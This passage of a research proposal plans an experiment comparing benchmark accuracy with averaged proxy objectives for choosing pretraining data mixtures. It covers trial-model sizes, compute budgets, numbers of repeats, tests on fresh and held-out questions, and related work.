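The search would then compare five objectives: benchmark accuracy, each of three proxies, and the average of the three proxies after rescaling them to the same spread. The natural mixture would be a baseline. All five objectives can be measured on the same set of small trial models, which makes the training compute and the number of trials equal. The researcher would also use the same regression, penalties and limits on repetition for every objective, and count the compute used for evaluation and for writing any solutions.

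Using the same trial models for every objective could still put accuracy at a disadvantage, since accuracy may need larger models to be informative. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with 134 million parameters uses as much compute as 16 runs with 34 million. A second version of the experiment should therefore let each objective use the trial size that suits it best, within the same total compute. A third should use trial models as large as the final one, because only then would the search optimise the target itself.

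For the report, the researcher would write fresh questions of the same kind as the target's and add held-out benchmarks with different formats and subjects. If the mixture chosen by accuracy leads only on the questions used in the search, its lead was due to chance. If it also leads on the fresh questions but not on the held-out benchmarks, the improvement is real but narrow. If the mixture chosen by the averaged proxy leads on both the fresh questions and the held-out benchmarks, combining proxies is better than choosing one or optimising the benchmark directly.

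With eight repeats, the main version needs 48 final models in addition to the first 25, for a total of 73 runs with one billion parameters. Eight sets of 75 trial models with 34 million parameters would add less compute than one more of these runs. DataDecide already includes 75 models of about one billion parameters, so an experiment of this size is feasible. A pilot should measure the spread first, because if it were twice as large, the experiment would need about 32 repeats instead of eight.

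A brief literature search found no study that had made this comparison, although one may exist. Li and colleagues come closest to optimising a combination of proxies, combining more than 200 losses, but they do not run the same search on accuracy directly. Meng and colleagues used both kinds of objective in AutoData, but they ran only one search with each, so the effect of the objective cannot be separated from luck. Repeating those searches and testing the results on fresh questions would be a simpler first step than building a new experiment.
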